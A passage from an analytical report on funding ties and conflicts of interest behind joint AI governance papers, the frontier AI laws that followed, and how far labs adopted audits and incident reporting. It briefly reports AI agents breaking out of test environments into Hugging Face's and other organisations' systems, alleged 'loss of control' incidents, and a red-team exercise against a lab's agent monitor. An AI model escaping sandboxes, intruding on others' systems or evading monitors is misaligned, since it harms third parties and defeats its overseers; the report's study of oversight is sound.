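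Shares give an author a more direct financial interest in regulation than a salary does. In a hypothetical case, an employee earns $300,000 a year and owns $2 million of the company's shares. A rule that reduced the company's value by 5% would reduce the value of those shares by $100,000, but the salary would probably stay the same. OpenAI staff had no shares in the company when they co-wrote the 2018 report, because it was then a non-profit. It created a profit-making arm in 2019, so staff who co-wrote the later papers may have had a financial stake in it.

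### What the papers tell readers

| Paper | Employers | Funders | Shares and outside work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 report | Listed for every author | Future of Life Institute, for part of the work | Not disclosed |
| 2020 report | Listed, with a note that one author did part of the work while at OpenAI | None named | Not disclosed |
| Evaluation paper | Listed for every author | None named | Not disclosed |
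| Regulation paper | Listed for every author | None named | One author marked as an OpenAI contractor; shares not disclosed |

The lists of employers help readers see what outside interests the authors may have had. Helen Toner, the fourth author of the 2018 report, worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI risk research now called Coefficient Giving. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thanked people who worked there. Some employers had interests unrelated to the labs. Two of the 2018 authors worked at Endgame, a computer security company that could benefit from warnings about AI-assisted hacking. An Intel employee co-wrote the 2020 report, which asked industry to work on security features for AI chips.

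But an employer's name doesn't show who funds the employer or what the author owns. The title pages and acknowledgements name only one funder, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Brundage and colleagues thanked it for a grant in their 2018 report but didn't give the amount. Elon Musk had donated $10 million to the institute in January 2015, and helped found OpenAI that December. Readers of the report can't tell whether any of Musk's money paid for it.

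Medical journals usually ask for much more disclosure. The disclosure form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors covers all support for the manuscript, with no time limit, and other relevant relationships from the previous three years. These include grants to the author's institution, consulting fees, shares and unpaid positions on boards. Allan Dafoe would have had to disclose on such a form that he advised GovAI while he worked at Google DeepMind. GovAI's researchers would have listed its donors, and lab staff would have listed their shares.

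The four papers came out as reports or preprints, so no journal editor required these disclosures. Leaving them out broke no rule, and some of the ties were public elsewhere. But a legislator reading a paper on licensing is unlikely to search several websites to find out who might gain from licensing.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI. As part of the arrangement, its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Since OpenAI was a non-profit, the grant gave Open Philanthropy influence over the lab but no share of any profits.

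Open Philanthropy disclosed on its grant page that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of its technical advisers and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister. The 2018 report, which came out 11 months later, lists Amodei only as an OpenAI employee.

The foundation also funded institutes whose researchers wrote with lab staff. It committed about £13 million to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2018 and $55 million in 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. In the 2020 report, five authors listed the Oxford institute as an affiliation and four listed the Georgetown one. Including the ten from OpenAI, 19 of the 59 authors came from organisations that had received one of these three grants.

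The grants supported the organisations' wider work, and there is no sign that Open Philanthropy commissioned the report. The other 40 authors included people from Google, Intel and universities with many sources of income. But the Oxford, Georgetown and OpenAI authors had a funder in common, which matters to anyone counting them as three independent voices.

### How GovAI pays for its work

GovAI said in its published funding policy that most of its money up to then had come from Open Philanthropy. It listed its other main funders as the Waking Up Foundation, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

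In 2023, when the evaluation and regulation papers came out, GovAI spent $3.9 million, including $2.5 million on staff and contractors. It received large donations from Open Philanthropy, two other foundations and an anonymous donor. GovAI acknowledged that it relied on a few funders and said it wanted more, but it was about to secure a commitment from Open Philanthropy that would cover most of its expenses for the next two years.

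GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as the year before. It named Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy as donors, along with many people who gave through online platforms. It didn't say how much each gave, so outsiders can't tell whether it has become less dependent on its largest funder.

GovAI's policy is that it "does not currently accept donations from for-profit organisations", so a lab can't pay for a favourable paper through a donation. But "currently" leaves room for change, and an organisation that might want a company's money later has some reason not to offend it now.

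The rule also doesn't exclude people or foundations that have invested in a lab. When Anthropic announced its first funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021, it named Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research among the investors. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led the round. Three of GovAI's main funders were therefore connected to the ownership of Anthropic, and Jack Clark of Anthropic later co-wrote the evaluation paper with two GovAI researchers.

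It is harder to say what these donors stood to gain. A licensing requirement might protect Anthropic from smaller competitors, but it might also delay its own products. People who worry about AI may also invest in a lab hoping to make it more careful. The investments are a good reason for disclosure, even though they are weak evidence of which policies the donors wanted.

### GovAI's rules on conflicts of interest

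GovAI asks its staff and affiliates to withdraw from any decision in which they have a moderate or strong conflict of interest. If the conflict is strong, they should also avoid giving opinions that could bias the decision. GovAI acknowledges in the policy that Dafoe's roles at GovAI and DeepMind called for particular care. For example, he should have stayed out of any GovAI discussion about whether to publish criticism of DeepMind.

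This is a sensible rule for running an organisation, but it doesn't cover papers written by people with a conflict of interest. Dafoe could withdraw from GovAI's decisions about DeepMind and still be the last author of a DeepMind paper that two GovAI researchers co-wrote. The policy also doesn't require GovAI to publish a record of who withdrew from which decisions.

The policy page still describes Effective Ventures as GovAI's sponsor and Dafoe as chair of its advisers, although both arrangements ended in 2024. GovAI's report for 2025 lists Jeffrey Ding, Tasha McCauley, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Toby Ord and Helen Toner as its board. Its British subsidiary has a separate board of three, two of whom are GovAI staff, so most of the outside oversight comes from the American parent. GovAI completed its first financial audit in 2025, covering its 2024 accounts. The 2025 report gives the directors'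 jobs but not whether any of them own shares in AI companies.

### Politico's reporting on Washington

Three months after the regulation paper appeared, Politico described a wider network in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023). The article reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places people with technical expertise in government. Critics feared that the network would draw Congress's attention to long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain technology companies sooner.

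The same foundation could fund both the people who wrote a joint paper and the people who advised legislators on its proposals. For example, a senator who receives a think tank's paper on frontier AI might ask a fellow in the office for a second opinion. If one donor funds both the think tank and the fellow, the senator may think that two independent experts agree.

The fellows' defenders reasonably reply that Congress has few technical experts of its own, and that an elected member's office decides whether to take a fellow and what work to give them. A fellow may also have held the same views before applying. Politico's reporting is good evidence that Open Philanthropy had access to policymakers, but the salaries alone don't show that any fellow changed a bill or followed a donor's instructions.

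### What auditors would have to disclose

Some of the same researchers have since proposed strict rules for auditors of AI companies. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed that auditors publicly disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between an auditing organisation and a company it audits, in either direction. Lead auditors could not directly own shares in the company. Others on the team could own some if they disclosed them, because many people with the right expertise have worked at a lab and hold its shares, which can be difficult to sell quickly while the company is private.

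An auditing firm would also keep its consulting separate from its audits and avoid depending too much on one client. Other industries often limit a single client to 10 or 15% of a firm's yearly fees, though Brundage and colleagues thought AI might need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers. GovAI got more than half of its money from one foundation, Open Philanthropy. The comparison isn't exact, since GovAI wasn't auditing the foundation, but the limits give an idea of how much dependence other professions accept.

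By these standards, nobody with OpenAI shares could have led a paper on how to regulate OpenAI. That would be too strict for a policy proposal, because anyone can examine the arguments in a published paper, whereas an auditor sees confidential records that readers can't check. The auditing paper's solution for recent lab employees would fit joint papers better. If a long waiting period would exclude too many experts, recent employees could work on a narrow technical part of an audit without leading it. Similarly, company staff could explain how training runs work in a joint paper, while people without a financial interest choose the recommendations.

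The auditing paper discloses about as much as the earlier joint papers. It lists its authors' employers, but its acknowledgements name no funder. Several authors work for organisations that test AI systems and could get more work if audits became common. Two work at the AI Underwriting Company, and the paper recommends particular attention to arrangements in which insurers pay for audits. Readers can see this connection from the listed employers. The recommendation may well be right, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk.

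### What a funding tie can prove

There is good evidence from other fields that funding can affect conclusions. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) found that drug and device studies with company sponsors reached favourable conclusions more often than other studies. The reviewers could see this because medicine has many comparable studies. The four policy papers address different questions, so they can't be compared in this way.

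The auditing paper cites a rare experiment on how to pay inspectors, *Truth-telling by third-party auditors and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new source of pay.

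A donor can also influence a field without changing anyone's mind. Suppose ten researchers want to write about AI policy, five on extreme risks and five on discrimination, but none can afford to without a grant. If donors fund four from the first group and one from the second, legislators will see four papers on extreme risks and one on discrimination. All five researchers may be sincere, and may have written exactly what they would have written with anyone else's money.

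This kind of selection fits what is known about Open Philanthropy better than bribery does. It openly funded work on catastrophic risks from AI, and many of the people it supported had already chosen the subject. Its grants are therefore some evidence that the papers advanced a movement's priorities. They are weaker evidence that the papers served the largest developers, even though the foundation had ties to two labs, because donors who fear a catastrophe may want rules that the labs would resist.

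An organisation that refuses corporate money can still depend on companies. Brundage and colleagues noted that outside testers may soften their criticism to keep their access to a lab's models, and a policy researcher who hopes company staff will co-write the next paper could feel the same pressure. A list of funders would not reveal that pressure. Early drafts and letters between authors, donors and employers would be better evidence, particularly if they showed who asked to weaken or remove a recommendation.

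## Which proposals became law and where the companies stood

By December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had written several of the regulation paper's proposals into law, mainly duties to publish safety plans and report problems. None of the four required developers to get a licence.

### Reporting to regulators

The US government acted on the reporting proposal within four months of the paper's publication. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which instructed the Commerce Department to make companies report on any "dual-use foundation models" they were training or planned to train, including how they protected a model from theft and what their red teams had found.

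Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some power over industry for national defence, so he didn't need a vote in Congress. His successor, Donald Trump, could also revoke the order without a vote, and did so on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In June 2026, Trump signed his own order on advanced models, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). The Congressional Research Service describes the new order's oversight of these models as voluntary and short of formal licensing or preclearance.

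Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce severe risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, order a model off the market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are close to the supervisory authority that Anderljung and colleagues described.

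### From SB 1047 to SB 53

With SB 1047, California's legislature tried to make developers legally responsible for preventing disasters. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the bill's two main parts. Developers of the largest models would have had to submit plans for testing for and preventing "critical harms", meaning certain events that caused mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. They would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid such harms, and the state's attorney general could have sought damages if they failed. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and protected whistleblowers.

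Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the country's first frontier AI safety law. Its main requirements, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), are that certain developers publish a safety framework, post a report before making a new model available, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services and report critical safety incidents.

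SB 53 has no general duty of reasonable care. Anderljung and colleagues wanted ethicists, academics and consumer representatives to help set safety standards, but under SB 53 each large developer writes its own framework and the state can penalise it for failing to follow it. A company that commits to little in its framework is therefore unlikely to be penalised. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of $500 million, the yearly revenue above which the law treats a developer as large.

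In one respect the law is broader than the joint papers. California's *SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk to include a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The evaluation paper's examples of extreme risk started at tens of thousands of deaths.

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, which would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315.

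### Incidents, whistleblowers and audits

Incident reporting has spread furthest, perhaps because it demands little of a careful company. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York gives them 72 hours. SB 53 also protects employees who work on safety and report a catastrophic danger.

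A similar bill, sponsored by a Republican, failed in Utah. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that HB 286 would have required safety plans and incident reports and let whistleblowers sue. It cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

Governments have been slower to require external scrutiny. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. Illinois will require independent audits starting in 2028.

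In September 2026, six years after the 2020 report proposed a task force on audits, California began to set rules for AI auditors when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026), SB 813 tells a state agency to draw up criteria for designating independent organisations that can assess AI risks, but doesn't itself oblige developers to hire them. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors, and from 2029 only people or firms on the register may carry out the audits that the law covers.

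### The unfinished federal bill

Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill would combine most of these measures. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that developers would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. The requirements would vary with the developer's size, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

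The main dispute is over the bill's effect on state laws. As introduced, it would have stopped states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her new version would require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to help build new AI, and that she might go ahead without her Republican co-author. As of early December, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

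The state laws may be vulnerable. In December 2025, Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directs officials to look for laws that make developers disclose or report information in ways that violate the Constitution (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025), and most of SB 53's requirements are about disclosure and reporting.

### What the compute thresholds trigger

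Most legislators based the decision about which models these rules cover on the amount of computation used in training. The regulation paper had suggested this as one option, with 10^26 FLOP as its example.

| Threshold | Measure | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | A presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify the Commission, test, reduce risks and report incidents |
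| 10^26 FLOP | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Reports to the federal government |
| 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in computing costs | SB 1047 (vetoed) | A safety plan and a duty of reasonable care |
| 10^26 FLOP | SB 53 | Reports on new models and on incidents; above $500 million in revenue, also a published framework and risk assessments |
| 10^26 FLOP | Utah's HB 286 (failed) | Safety duties, heaviest for companies earning at least $500 million a year |
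| 10^26 FLOP | FRONTIER Act (not passed) | Transparency, risk plans, incident reports and outside review, varying with the developer's size |

By the usual formula, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. EU law presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk and requires the company to test it for severe dangers, but the model falls outside California's SB 53.

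Ball and Ramakrishnan think training compute is a poor guide to danger. It leaves out whatever a model gains from computation in use. In September 2024, the month SB 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI released the first version of o1, a model that answers better when given more time to work through a question. A smaller model, o1-mini, outperformed many of the leading models at coding and mathematics, but SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

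What counts as training is also unclear. Developers used to spend about 99% of their training compute on the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. By 2025, industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20% of the total. If the first stage takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the later stages make up 1% of the total, the total is about 9.1 × 10^25 and the model stays below the threshold. If they make up 20%, the total is about 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. States could also count failed runs or computer-generated training data differently, so one state's law might cover a model that another's doesn't.

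Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers as organisations, based on a measure such as yearly spending on AI research. SB 53 partly does this, since it uses a revenue test to determine which developers have the heaviest duties. A revenue test also protects small companies better than a compute threshold does, which weakens the argument that such laws shut out competitors. But a revenue test could miss a well-funded laboratory that has a powerful model and few sales.

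### Altman's two answers on licensing

Licensing is the proposal critics most often cite as an example of regulatory capture. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was briefly among its best-known supporters. On 16 May 2023, he proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could withdraw licences. Microsoft, whose chief scientist Eric Horvitz co-wrote the regulation paper, also called for licences that month.

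The regulation paper, which several of Altman's employees co-wrote, appeared seven weeks later and was more cautious about licences than he was. Google was even less supportive. In June 2023 it told the Commerce Department that it preferred existing regulators, with guidance from a standards agency, to a new department for AI. Yet two Google DeepMind researchers were then co-writing a paper that discussed licences.

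In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license developers of advanced models, but Congress never enacted the proposal. In March 2025, Axios (2025) reported that the leading companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and beating China. By May, Altman had changed his mind too, and told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI.

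Licensing has since returned to Congress in the FRONTIER Act. According to Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for independent checks on AI, the Act would license the organisations that assess developers and let the government revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable. The developers themselves would not need a licence. Of the major AI powers, China comes closest to licensing. Since 2023 it has required many public chatbot services to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, but its rules are largely about content.

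### OpenAI and Anthropic on the other laws

Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to weaken the EU's AI Act. In a paper for the European Commission, OpenAI had argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. Two weeks after Time's article, the regulation paper, which OpenAI staff helped write, argued that rules for particular uses would not be enough for the most capable general-purpose models. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) pointed out that it had been the first American company to sign the code of practice under the AI Act.

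In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier safety and that the bill might drive AI companies out of California. The first argument was consistent with the regulation paper, which had left open which authority should act. But Congress was not close to passing a law, so without the state bill there would be no binding rules for the time being. Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, including fewer penalties before any harm had occurred. After the legislature amended the bill, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it.

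Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI originally opposed the law but later pushed to toughen it. By June 2026 OpenAI supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, while asking Congress to override state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework existed.

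OpenAI went further on 9 September 2026. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety rules, including common tests, independent assessment and incident reports. He also wanted developers to notify an organisation promptly if a model broke through that organisation's security and reached its systems or data. He endorsed four California bills, including SB 813, AB 1405 and AB 1864. AB 1864 would require companies that synthesise genes to screen orders for dangerous sequences, which the regulation paper had also recommended.

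Stanciuc reports that OpenAI also asked Congress to require an alignment test before deployment. Lehane's post mentions such a test only as one OpenAI had introduced for its own model, Astra, before wider use inside the company. The difference matters because a law requiring models to pass a test before release would be close to a licence.

Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the California bills, and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* instead calls the statement a reversal, says the company had lobbied against some of the bills, and connects the change to public alarm after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing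 to sell shares to the public. Having to obey several state laws while investors are nervous gives a company commercial reasons to want one national standard.

Critics close to the White House said the companies want rules that raise costs for smaller competitors. That doesn't fit Lehane's proposals well, because he wanted the rules to cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories and to exempt start-ups and most open models. A challenger about to join that handful, however, would not be exempt.

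### How much the papers influenced the laws

GovAI reports that experts cited the regulation paper in testimony to both houses of Congress. One of them, the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, testified about three weeks after the paper came out. GovAI also says its report on open models came up in the final negotiations over the AI Act. These citations show that people involved in the debate had read the work, but not that it changed any law.

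The dates also suggest that others could have reached similar ideas without the paper by Anderljung and colleagues. In a footnote, the paper quoted Jason Matheny, head of the think tank RAND, who had already called for a licensing regime, and referred readers to the hearing at which Altman spoke. It also cited a January 2022 poll in which 52% of Americans supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, and a later one in which 70% did. The European Parliament had drafted its own rules for foundation models before the paper appeared.

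The wording of Biden's executive order is much better evidence. Anderljung and colleagues listed four examples of dangerous capabilities: helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive disinformation, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". The order defines a dual-use foundation model with three examples: weapons, cyberattacks and "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". It keeps the paper's sequence, leaves out disinformation and uses the same figure of 10^26 FLOP.

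The number alone could be a coincidence, because 10^26 is a round figure a little above what anyone had used in 2023, but the shared phrase is harder to explain as one. Whoever drafted the order had probably read the paper or talked to someone who had worked on it, unless the phrase in both came from an earlier text. The British government's definition of frontier AI was also nearly identical to one that three of the authors had published. In both cases, it is unclear whether the borrowed words came from company staff or from their co-authors.

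An analysis by the California Legislature (2025) names three organisations as the source of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. None of them is a lab, and GovAI isn't on the list. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, amended it to include the findings of a working group Newsom had convened, whose report emphasised transparency. The bill would also set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud service for researchers. This resembles the 2020 report's call for governments to fund computing power for academics, but the resemblance is the only evidence of a connection.

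The influence in Europe was more direct but came later. Anderljung, who co-wrote the regulation paper, helped lead the drafting of the code of practice, which explains what the AI Act requires. The legislature had already decided on the duties by then.

### What the pattern fits

OpenAI's record looks more like an attempt to limit its own obligations than an attempt to keep competitors out. The best evidence that the largest developers used the joint papers to build barriers against competitors is Altman's support for licensing in 2023. But licensing is the measure they would most be expected to keep pushing for if that were their aim, and by 2025 Altman had turned against prior approval. OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, which would have made it legally responsible for avoiding disasters, and came to accept milder transparency laws. The weakness of the American laws is therefore better evidence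 of industry influence than their existence.

The EU's fines and Illinois's audits of the largest developers are some evidence that the papers served the public. Laws that let companies write their own standards are weaker evidence.

The American measures best match the aims of the movement concerned with extreme risks, since they concentrate on catastrophes and the most powerful models. Colorado, by contrast, passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued, and in May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that relies on notices to the public. The privacy group EPIC complained that the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). So a leading law on present harms became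 weaker while laws on catastrophic risk spread, as the ethics critics had feared. But the lawsuits came from a company and a government that wanted less regulation, and there is no sign that concern about extreme risks played any part in them.

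## Whether the labs did what their own staff recommended

Developers could have followed most of the joint papers' recommendations without a new law. In the month the 2020 report came out, a lab could have measured the computing power used for one project or let an outsider read its records. OpenAI said at the time that it would be looking to adopt several of the report's mechanisms, so it is fair to compare what it later did with what the report recommended.

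### The ten recommendations of 2020

In the table below, the verdict says so where somebody other than a lab did most of the work.

| Recommendation | What the labs have done | What others have done | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task force on third-party auditing | Let outsiders review some risk assessments from 2025; Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host evaluators in late 2026 | Non-profits have proposed standards for audits | Partly done |
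| Red teaming | Attack their own models and invite outsiders to do so | British and American government institutes test some models | Done |
| Bias and safety bounties | OpenAI and Anthropic have offered payments for ways round their safeguards | Twitter ran a bias bounty in 2021 | Partly done |
| Incident sharing | OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of serious incidents in 2026 | The EU and some American states require certain reports | Partly done |
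| Audit trails | Keep transcripts of what their models do, which some investigators have seen | Standards for outside assessment are at an early stage | Partly done |
| Interpretability | Conduct research; OpenAI is letting a specialist company study its models | Universities and companies do research too | Done |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Google gives away tools for federated learning and differential privacy | Academics develop methods | Partly done |
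| Secure hardware | Use chips that other companies mostly design | Nvidia has built secure enclaves into AI chips | Partly done, mainly by chipmakers |
| High-precision compute measurement | Treat much of this information as a trade secret | The European Commission has published methods for estimating training compute | Not done |
| Computing power for academia | Give some outside researchers free use of models | California has planned a public cloud service | Partly done, by governments |

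The labs followed their staff's advice most closely when it served their own interests. A growing number already had red teams in 2020, and understanding how its models work can also help a company build better models.

Competition made developers more secretive, which hindered the compute measurement that Brundage and colleagues had requested. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that the company can't share publicly. Anthropic proposes to let evaluators see such material and report their conclusions, which could help the public judge its safety claims but wouldn't give other researchers a method to copy.

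Incident sharing changed most in 2026, and became more open than Brundage and colleagues could have expected in 2020. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, documented the first case with Redwood Research and then began to investigate Anthropic's.

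However, the labs may not have disclosed other incidents. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet.

### Outside reviews before the 2026 pledges

At first the labs offered much less than the independent audits recommended in the 2023 evaluation paper. METR grew out of ARC Evals, the team that had tested GPT-4 before its release. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes the group's early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots, and says that outside evaluators need formal arrangements and commitments about access.

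By October 2025, METR was doing something closer to an audit. Anthropic had written a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning that the models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR published its assessment as *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Featured Research* lists two more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, from March and May 2026, and an exercise in which METR tried to defeat the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

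Anthropic had assessed the risks of AI systems that automate AI research, partly by surveying how people used its model. In its May review, METR (2026) concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the way Anthropic framed the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

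This is good evidence that an outside reviewer could read a lab's confidential reasoning and publicly reject it. But Anthropic chose the reviewer, METR, and a reviewer can show that an argument is weak without obliging the company to change its plans.

The industry's own account leaves the developer in charge. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practice among the forum's members, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and gives outside assessors three possible functions:

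- **Confirmation.** Assessors check the developer's own work, for example by repeating a test in which a model came out just below a dangerous threshold.
- **Robustness.** They test the model with methods of their own, or attack its safeguards as a criminal might.
- **Supplementation.** They provide expertise or labour that the developer lacks, such as knowledge of biological weapons.

An assessor who does only the last of these is closer to a contractor than an auditor. The forum wrote that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but not replace it. Shevlane and colleagues had also seen no substitute for internal testing. But they wanted governments to require external audits of highly capable models, whereas the forum described assessments that developers arrange "where appropriate", at the times and depths they think useful.

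The forum acknowledges that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments in August 2025, and that their results were hard to compare without technical standards. It also says that repeating a company's test exactly may require techniques the company considers secret.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, sets a much higher standard. It defines an audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims and practices, based on deep access to non-public information. The audit would cover misuse, unintended AI behaviour, information security, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. Like the 2023 evaluation paper, the paper leaves out structural risks such as economic transformation.

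People who read an audit need to know how much it can establish. The paper therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | How far readers can rely on it | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with some safeguards switched off, plus a few internal documents | The auditor depends heavily on what the company says | Yes, after early pilots |
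| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Important systems in more depth, internal safety documents, records of decisions and staff in several departments | The auditor can check some of the company's statements and judge its wider practices | Expected by early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | All models, including their internal workings, and any other area of concern | The audit should find subtler errors and address possible deception | No |
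| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | The company's systems, computing hardware and management | The auditor can rule out any deception large enough to matter | No |

Suppose a company says it tested whether a model could help with cyberattacks and found nothing alarming. In an AAL-1 audit, outsiders can run their own tests on the model but may have to accept a written statement about how the company trained it. In an AAL-2 audit, they can also repeat some of the company's tests, read samples of the training logs, ask employees whether managers follow the official rules, and check that the model they tested is the one customers use. An AAL-4 auditor would assume that the company might be hiding another model and would look for unexplained use of its chips.

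An auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A lab may tightly control its best-known product while its engineers use a more powerful model with fewer restrictions. It may also change a filter the week after the audit, so that the conclusion no longer applies. The paper therefore recommends that auditors examine companies as a whole and that each finding lapse when its assumptions stop being true.

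Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced companies. They described AAL-1 as the best of current practice and counted METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic among the first audits to reach it. In December 2025, most evaluators were well below that level because they had the same access to a model as any customer. Some developers did not name the evaluators they had used. Assessments usually covered a single point in time, focused more on models than on the people managing them, and depended on the company's goodwill.

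The paper also proposes that private organisations do most of the auditing, because governments have difficulty keeping enough experts and because giving one institution all the power over AI oversight would be risky. Governments would set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors. A separate body, similar to the American board that oversees accounting firms, would audit the auditors. Public agencies could require audits before buying AI for uses such as health care or defence.

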